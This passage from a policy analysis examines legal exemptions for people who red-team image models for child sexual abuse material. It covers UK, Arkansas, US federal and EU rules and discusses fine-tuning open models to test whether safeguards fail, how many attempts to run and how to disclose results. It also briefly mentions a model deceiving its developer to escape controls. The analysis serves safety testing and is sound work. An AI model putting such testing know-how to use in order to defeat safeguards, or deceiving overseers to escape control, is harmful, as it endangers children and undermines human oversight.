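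To measure the loss in England and Wales, someone would have to start counting before the exemption takes effect. Much of this testing happens inside companies that publish little about it, and years later their staff may not be able to work out which tests they decided not to run.

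## Exemptions for authorised and good-faith testers

British ministers have the power to exempt people who test image models, but so far they have not used it. The United States has one relevant state law and several proposals. All of these would let careful people run tests that might otherwise be crimes. They differ in who decides whether a test is legitimate, and in whether the tester learns of that decision before testing or in court.

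### Four legal forms

Suppose three university researchers have downloaded an open-weight image model. Its developer claims that a new training method stops the model from generating CSAM, even after fine-tuning. The team wants to fine-tune the model on lawful pictures and then try several hundred prompts on a computer with no internet connection. If the developer is wrong, the team will have made illegal images.

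A legislature could exclude certain kinds of testing from the scope of the offence. Researchers whose work fits the description commit no crime and need nobody's permission. But they have to judge for themselves whether it fits, and if they misread the wording, they may not find out until they are prosecuted.

With a defence at trial, the test is still covered by the offence, but the accused can avoid conviction by showing a good reason. In an example unrelated to AI testing, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence, not yet in force, of possessing pornographic images of strangulation. People have a defence if they prove they had "a legitimate reason for being in possession of the image".

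Older English law has a similar defence for possessing or sharing indecent images of children, but not for making them. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), a university lecturer claimed to have collected such images for research. The High Court accepted that research could be a legitimate reason, but told other courts to be sceptical and to ask whether the accused was a genuine researcher with no alternative to holding the material, or someone using research as a pretence. The university team might well satisfy a court on that point, but only after a police search, a charge and a long wait for trial.

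Under advance authorisation, an official approves the tester before the test. The tester would know whether the test was allowed before generating anything, but would have to apply and wait, and a refusal would end the project. Officials would also have a reason to refuse doubtful applications, because the public would blame them if a tester they had approved leaked images.

A prosecutor can promise not to charge people who meet certain conditions, as the US Justice Department did for good-faith security research in 2022. This does not change the law, so testers would have to trust that the promise will last and that no other prosecutor can bring the case.

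| Legal form | Who decides whether the test is legitimate | What can still go wrong for the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from scope | The tester, and later a court if a prosecutor disagrees | Misreading the wording |
| Defence at trial | A court, after a charge | Arrest, legal costs, failing to prove the reason |
| Advance authorisation | An official, before the test | Refusal, delay, breaking a condition |
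| Prosecutor's promise | A prosecutor, usually in general terms | A change of policy, another prosecutor, a lawsuit |

A law can combine these forms. Under section 111 of the British Act, ministers would approve testers in advance, and those testers would have a defence if prosecuted.

### What section 111 could cover

Section 111 lets the Secretary of State create "defences to relevant offences for persons who are authorised" to test technology. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the bill had at first allowed only testing for CSAM. The amendments of November 2025 extended it to advice on grooming, extreme pornography, and non-consensual intimate imagery. The power applies throughout the United Kingdom, and Hanson told the House of Lords that the Scottish Government and Northern Ireland's justice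 department both wanted the defence (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*).

Under the Act, an authorised person may investigate whether someone has made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, as a charity might when examining a suspicious add-on file. An authorised person may also test whether a technology could create such material, as a developer needs to do before releasing an ordinary image generator. The defence can extend to anything done "in connection with" either activity.

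That breadth is useful because a single test can involve several offences. For England and Wales, section 112 lists twelve provisions that the defence may cover, and they match the steps of a red team's work fairly well.

| What a tester might do | Offences on the list |
|---|---|
| Generate a realistic abuse image of a child | Making an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph |
| Keep the image as evidence | Possessing an indecent or prohibited image of a child |
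| Send it to the engineer who will fix the model | Distributing an indecent photograph, publishing an obscene article, sending indecent material over a public network |
| Hold a model that someone has adapted to produce abuse images | Possessing a child sexual abuse image generator |
| Write down how the safeguard failed | Possessing a "paedophile manual" |
| Ask a model to undress a photograph of an adult | Creating a purported intimate image, or requesting one |

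The list in section 112 seems to have a gap. It includes the offence covering tools for making CSAM, but not the equivalent new offence for intimate images of adults, section 66I of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which Mai and colleagues describe. Unless another provision protects them, people authorised to test a "nudify" program could have a defence for the pictures but not for the program. Ministers can fix this by regulation. The Home Office said in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that it wanted the power to amend the list partly in case Parliament forgot to update it.

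It is also unclear how far "in connection with" extends. A developer that finds a weakness may want to keep the illegal outputs and train a better filter on them. The Act defines testing by the aim of finding out what a technology can create. Training the filter would follow from such a test, but its purpose would be to build a detector. An interpretability team that wants to know how a model combines the concepts of a child and sexual conduct would have the same difficulty. The regulations, or the conditions attached to each authorisation, could settle whether the exemption covers such work.

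### Who could be authorised, and on what terms

The UK government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), names AI developers and child protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation as likely testers. Ministers may also authorise officials in their own departments. The Act does not bar them from authorising a university, but no university is entitled to approval.

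Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, change them, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. They can also charge fees to recover the cost of processing applications and checking compliance. Such a fee would be negligible for an AI company but could matter to a few academics with a small grant.

The regulations may also create new criminal offences for breaking the conditions, punishable only by a fine. The Act leaves open whether a tester who breaks a condition also loses the defence. Suppose the conditions require the university team to delete every image within 24 hours, and a faulty script leaves some in place for two days. The team would face a fine if it keeps the defence, but without it, team members could be charged with making indecent images of children, which carries up to ten years in prison. The Home Office memorandum discusses fines as a way to deal with "authorised,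 but non-compliant, testers", which suggests that such testers would keep the defence, but they would need to see that in the regulations before relying on it.

The Home Office said it left so much to regulations because the conditions will be technical, AI changes quickly, and ministers may need to approve new testers promptly to avoid a gap in testing. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations before they take effect, but Parliament has no say over individual authorisations, which the Home Office called "essentially a contractual or regulatory process".

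These are good reasons for keeping technical conditions out of the Act, but weaker reasons for leaving out an applicant's basic rights. Section 110 of the same Act, on verifying the age and consent of people who appear in online pornography, expressly allows regulations to provide for appeals against a regulator's decisions. Section 111 mentions neither appeals nor deadlines. The regulations could add them, and a refused applicant could ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful, but court review is a slow and expensive way to get permission for a test.

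Section 111 has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it gives nobody a defence until ministers make the regulations. Mai and colleagues reported in November that officials were still putting the scheme into operation. Three of the four work at the UK's AI Security Institute, so they were well placed to know.

Meanwhile the Act has made some research riskier. The offence of possessing a CSAM generator was due to take effect on the same day as section 111. In the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Home Office says the offence has defences for the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, Ofcom. Other organisations have to wait for the testing regulations. The factsheet also says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", since it targets people who optimise models to produce CSAM, but this offers little reassurance to researchers who adapt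 a model to test its safeguards.

### The demand for compulsory testing

Section 111 would permit testing without requiring it. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the plan but told the BBC that "this cannot be optional" (*UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*). Govender wanted AI developers to be legally required to use the new provision.

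An exemption helps companies that want to test but have held back for fear of prosecution. It doesn't affect companies that would rather not know what testing would find, and xAI's slow response to Grok's images suggests that such companies exist. A voluntary scheme might therefore make the more careful companies' products safer without improving the worst ones.

Thousands of people publish modified image models, many as a hobby. Requiring every developer to try to produce CSAM with their own models would spread illegal images among people with no secure place to keep them, and would give offenders an excuse for making such images. Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting the duty to companies whose image generators have many users, and by letting those companies hire an authorised body to run the test.

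Parliament cannot sensibly require a test until developers have a lawful way to run it, so any duty to test would have to follow the regulations. In the meantime, ministers could ask large developers to disclose whether anyone has tested their image models for CSAM. That would put some pressure on developers without anyone generating more images.

### Arkansas and its limits

The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025) excludes from two of the state's CSAM offences computer-generated material that results from "adversarial testing conducted in good faith" to prevent, detect or reduce the risk of AI systems generating such material. The exclusion does not protect anyone who tests for "personal or exploitative purposes". The governor signed the bill on 22 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences*.

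The definitions narrow the exclusion considerably. It protects an "interactive computer service", a term from federal internet law that mainly describes online platforms and service providers. The testing must also take place in a controlled environment and "in collaboration with an artificial intelligence developer".

The university team might meet the requirement to be an interactive computer service, because the federal definition mentions systems operated by educational institutions. It is less certain whether that would also protect the individual researchers. The requirement to collaborate with a developer is a bigger obstacle, because the team has nobody to collaborate with if the company that released the model ignores its emails. The team could argue that it became a developer too by fine-tuning the model, but relying on that argument without legal advice would be unwise. Even if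 the team won all these arguments, it could still face federal charges.

The requirement to collaborate helps exclude impostors. It also lets a developer prevent independent tests of its own model by declining to take part, and a developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to decline.

### Federal proposals in the United States

Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who has made the most developed case for a federal exemption, wants Congress to pass a short, narrow law that lets companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. As an example of the kind of bill that can pass, Pfefferkorn told Mithani about the REPORT Act of 2024, which made companies keep their reports of CSAM for longer and passed the Senate by unanimous consent. After the Grok scandal, Pfefferkorn called for immediate hearings, arguing that the government had protected good-faith security researchers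 only after major hacks by Russian adversaries (Newser's *Child Pornography Laws Have a Major Flaw* (2026) summarises the article).

The Justice Department could act faster by publishing a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute this kind of testing. Pfefferkorn cites the department's 2022 policy on security research as a precedent. But a comfort letter would protect testers less than that policy, because federal law has no time limit for felony charges under the main child exploitation statutes. A tester who relied on a letter in 2027 could in theory face charges twenty years later if officials had since withdrawn it. A court might refuse to let the government punish someone for trusting its written assurance, but university lawyers would still have to consider the risk. State prosecutors could also ignore the letter.

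A president could issue an executive order, but a successor could revoke it just as easily. President Trump revoked President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. One of those orders had led to a government report that noted the legal barriers to testing for CSAM and called for more research on how to do it. Individual companies could also make private agreements with the Justice Department. Pfefferkorn objects that this would not work for large numbers of companies, and it would be of little use to a university that has no regular contact with the department.

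In *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (April 2026), OpenAI asks states to protect good-faith efforts to "conduct safety research and red-teaming" and to detect and report abuse. It also asks federal policymakers for clear protection for "good-faith image-based red teaming", in cooperation with the Justice Department. The proposal presents the safe harbour as protection for "providers", the companies that run AI and online services, and does not mention independent researchers.

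OpenAI adds that the safe harbour should not cover "negligent, reckless, or unlawful conduct". A legislature could not simply copy those words, because generating CSAM is unlawful conduct that the safe harbour needs to allow. The law would have to name the offences it suspends, as section 112 does in Britain.

Another of OpenAI's recommendations could increase the risk to testers. The company wants states to make clear that trying to produce CSAM is a crime even when a safeguard blocks the attempt. This would help prosecutors deal with offenders who keep probing a system, but red teams also probe systems repeatedly. If a state adopted the rule on attempts without the safe harbour, a prosecutor might argue that someone testing a text filter with the image generator disconnected had attempted to produce CSAM. The tester should have a good defence, that nobody intended to obtain an image, but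 might have to make it in court.

The US Congress' *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) would direct a federal agency to write guidelines for finding and removing CSAM from training data. BillTrack50 reports that developers who followed them would get legal protection, except for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and that the bill went to a Senate committee in July 2025. It would have helped people like those who downloaded LAION-5B, but it does not cover testing what a model generates.

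The US *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, which the Senate has passed, would limit the liability of companies that store CSAM for law enforcement agencies. According to BillTrack50, a company would need a contract with an agency and would have to meet security requirements. This bill does not cover testing either, but its passage in the Senate shows that senators will accept an exemption in this area when it protects a small, identifiable group doing a specific job. That is a point in favour of Pfefferkorn's narrow approach.

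### Impostors and large companies

Opponents of a testing exemption worry that offenders would pose as testers. Pfefferkorn responds that the exemption should protect only people whom a company employs or has under contract, so that an offender at home could not claim to be doing safety research.

An offender with a downloaded model can make images without an exemption, so the exemption would be useful mainly as an excuse after being caught. How much it helps depends on its legal form. A good-faith defence gives every accused person something to argue, and a jury might occasionally believe a liar. An authorisation scheme gives an impostor almost no help, because the police can check whether the person's name is on the list.

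An offender could still work for an authorised organisation. Police forces and hotlines already face this danger, and they can reduce it with background checks, logs that staff cannot edit, and a rule that nobody handles the images alone. These measures work as well in a university as in a company. The fear of impostors is therefore a good reason to require approval and supervision, but not to require that testers work for an AI developer.

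Some people in Congress object for a different reason. Pfefferkorn told Mithani about hearing that safer red teaming would just help "Big Tech", which "ought to be punished, not helped". But an exemption for testing would not excuse a company that released a dangerous product. Testing could make the company's position worse, because a company that released a model after seeing it fail could no longer claim ignorance.

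Managers may prefer not to test if lawyers can use every failed test against their company. But if the exemption prevents anyone from ever using the results, a company could test, ignore what it found and still be protected. A reasonable compromise would protect the company from prosecution for making the images during the test, but let a regulator or court consider what it did afterwards.

The objection about large companies is more persuasive when applied to who gets the exemption. If only developers and their contractors may run the test, the public has to take their word for the result. A company could advertise that it had tested its image generator for CSAM, and no outsider could lawfully run the test to verify the claim.

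### Research provisions in AI statutes

General laws on AI also mention research and testing, but mostly to exempt people who build or study AI from duties under the same law. These exemptions do not suspend the criminal law or override a company's terms of service.

The EU's AI Act exempts systems built solely for research. It also exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system before release, except testing in real-world conditions. Independent researchers can benefit from both exemptions. For example, a university that builds a small model to study deception does not have to comply with the Act's rules for commercial products. But the exemptions do not give the university a right to test anyone else's model, or protect it if doing so breaks a contract or a national criminal law.

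The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, gives outside testers more protection. In its safety and security chapter, signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model and publishing the findings. The evaluators must meet conditions such as leaving user data alone and following the company's disclosure policy. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. But it is still a promise by companies, and Meta declined to sign.

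California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain their approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". A developer can comply by describing the evaluators it chose, so the law does not require it to give other testers access to its models. The law's whistleblower protection covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which leaves out independent researchers. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state, but the law does not protect testing that might reveal one.

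SB 53 also exempts some testing inside companies from incident reporting. A developer must report certain cases in which a model deceives it to escape its controls, but only when this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without those words, a safety team that provoked deception in a test might have had to report its own experiment as an incident.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 excluded accredited universities from its definition of a large developer when they were "engaging in academic research". This would help a university that trained a very large model, which few can afford to do, but not a professor who wants to test a commercial model.

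| Law or code | What it does for research | What an independent tester of someone else's model gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Excludes research systems and most testing before release | Freedom from the Act's duties, but no access |
| EU code of practice | Signatories promise not to retaliate against qualifying evaluators | Some protection, if the developer has signed |
| California's SB 53 | Requires disclosure about third-party assessment and keeps provoked deception out of incident reports | A way to report incidents |
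| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Excludes universities doing academic research from developers' duties | Nothing specific |

None of this would help the university team with its image model, because the obstacle there is the law on CSAM. An exemption has to appear in that law or refer to it by name.

### Choices for a drafter

A drafter who wants to allow such testing has to decide who qualifies. Limiting the exemption to developers and their contractors is simple to enforce but excludes independent researchers. Exempting anyone who behaves responsibly would include them, and the 2017 changes to the Wassenaar controls took this approach for people who disclose software flaws. It is riskier for CSAM, where the output itself causes harm and offenders have a motive to pose as researchers. Approving institutions, including universities, seems better for CSAM because an institution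 can check its staff and has a reputation to lose.

Drafters could treat less harmful acts more leniently. Sending prompts to a filter that cannot produce an image creates no illegal material, so the law could exclude such tests from the offence and require authorisation only for tests that might generate an image.

The exemption also has to cover every step of the work. A team that may generate an image but not show it to anyone can neither have an expert confirm that the image is illegal nor help the developer fix the model. Section 112 covers these steps by listing offences of making, possessing and distributing.

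The number of illegal images needed depends on what the test is meant to find out. To check whether a safeguard works, the university team could stop at the first failure, so it would make at most one illegal image. If it made 300 independent attempts with no failures, it could say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate was below about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05.

Measuring how badly a safeguard fails takes many more attempts. If the true failure rate is around 20%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 250 attempts and produces around 50 illegal images. A drafter could let authorised testers run the smaller tests routinely and ask for a separate justification for the larger ones, which developers comparing two versions of a safeguard would sometimes have.

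Other safeguards can limit the harm from any images the team does make. The computer can stay offline, software can blur or encrypt each output, and an authorised hotline can do any necessary viewing. The British government has promised to consult experts in AI and child safety on protecting data, preventing leaks and supporting researchers' wellbeing. If the resulting conditions require every tester to build a secure laboratory, only large organisations will apply. A shared facility that approved teams could book would be cheaper and leave officials fewer places to inspect.

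Someone also has to decide on applications. A minister answers to Parliament but may be reluctant to approve a test that could cause a scandal or embarrass a company the government wants to attract. A university ethics board understands research but has no authority over the criminal law. An independent regulator with published criteria and a deadline for decisions would probably be fairer to applicants, though it would take time and money to set up. Whoever decides should give reasons for a refusal, so that the applicant can correct a weak plan.

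Publication may be the hardest choice. The usual practice in computer security is to tell the vendor privately and publish after a fix, and Mai and colleagues explain why this does not transfer well. No central body coordinates reports of this kind of AI misuse. Some services that researchers would have to notify make their money from abusive images, so a warning would mainly help them avoid detection.

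For a commercial image generator, a testing team could give the working prompts only to the developer, then publish the number of attempts, the number of failures and whether the developer had fixed the problem. The developer should have time to respond but no power to block publication, because otherwise only results that companies like would be published.

The university team's model is a harder case because nobody can recall downloaded weights. Announcing that the model's safeguard fails after fine-tuning would tell offenders which model to use, however long the team waited. Keeping the result secret would leave the developer's claim unchallenged, and other companies might copy a method that does not work. The team could first tell the sites that host the model, so they could remove it, and then publish the finding about the training method without the settings that defeated it. Some offenders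 would still learn something from the paper, and a drafter has to decide whether researchers may accept that risk or need an official's approval first.
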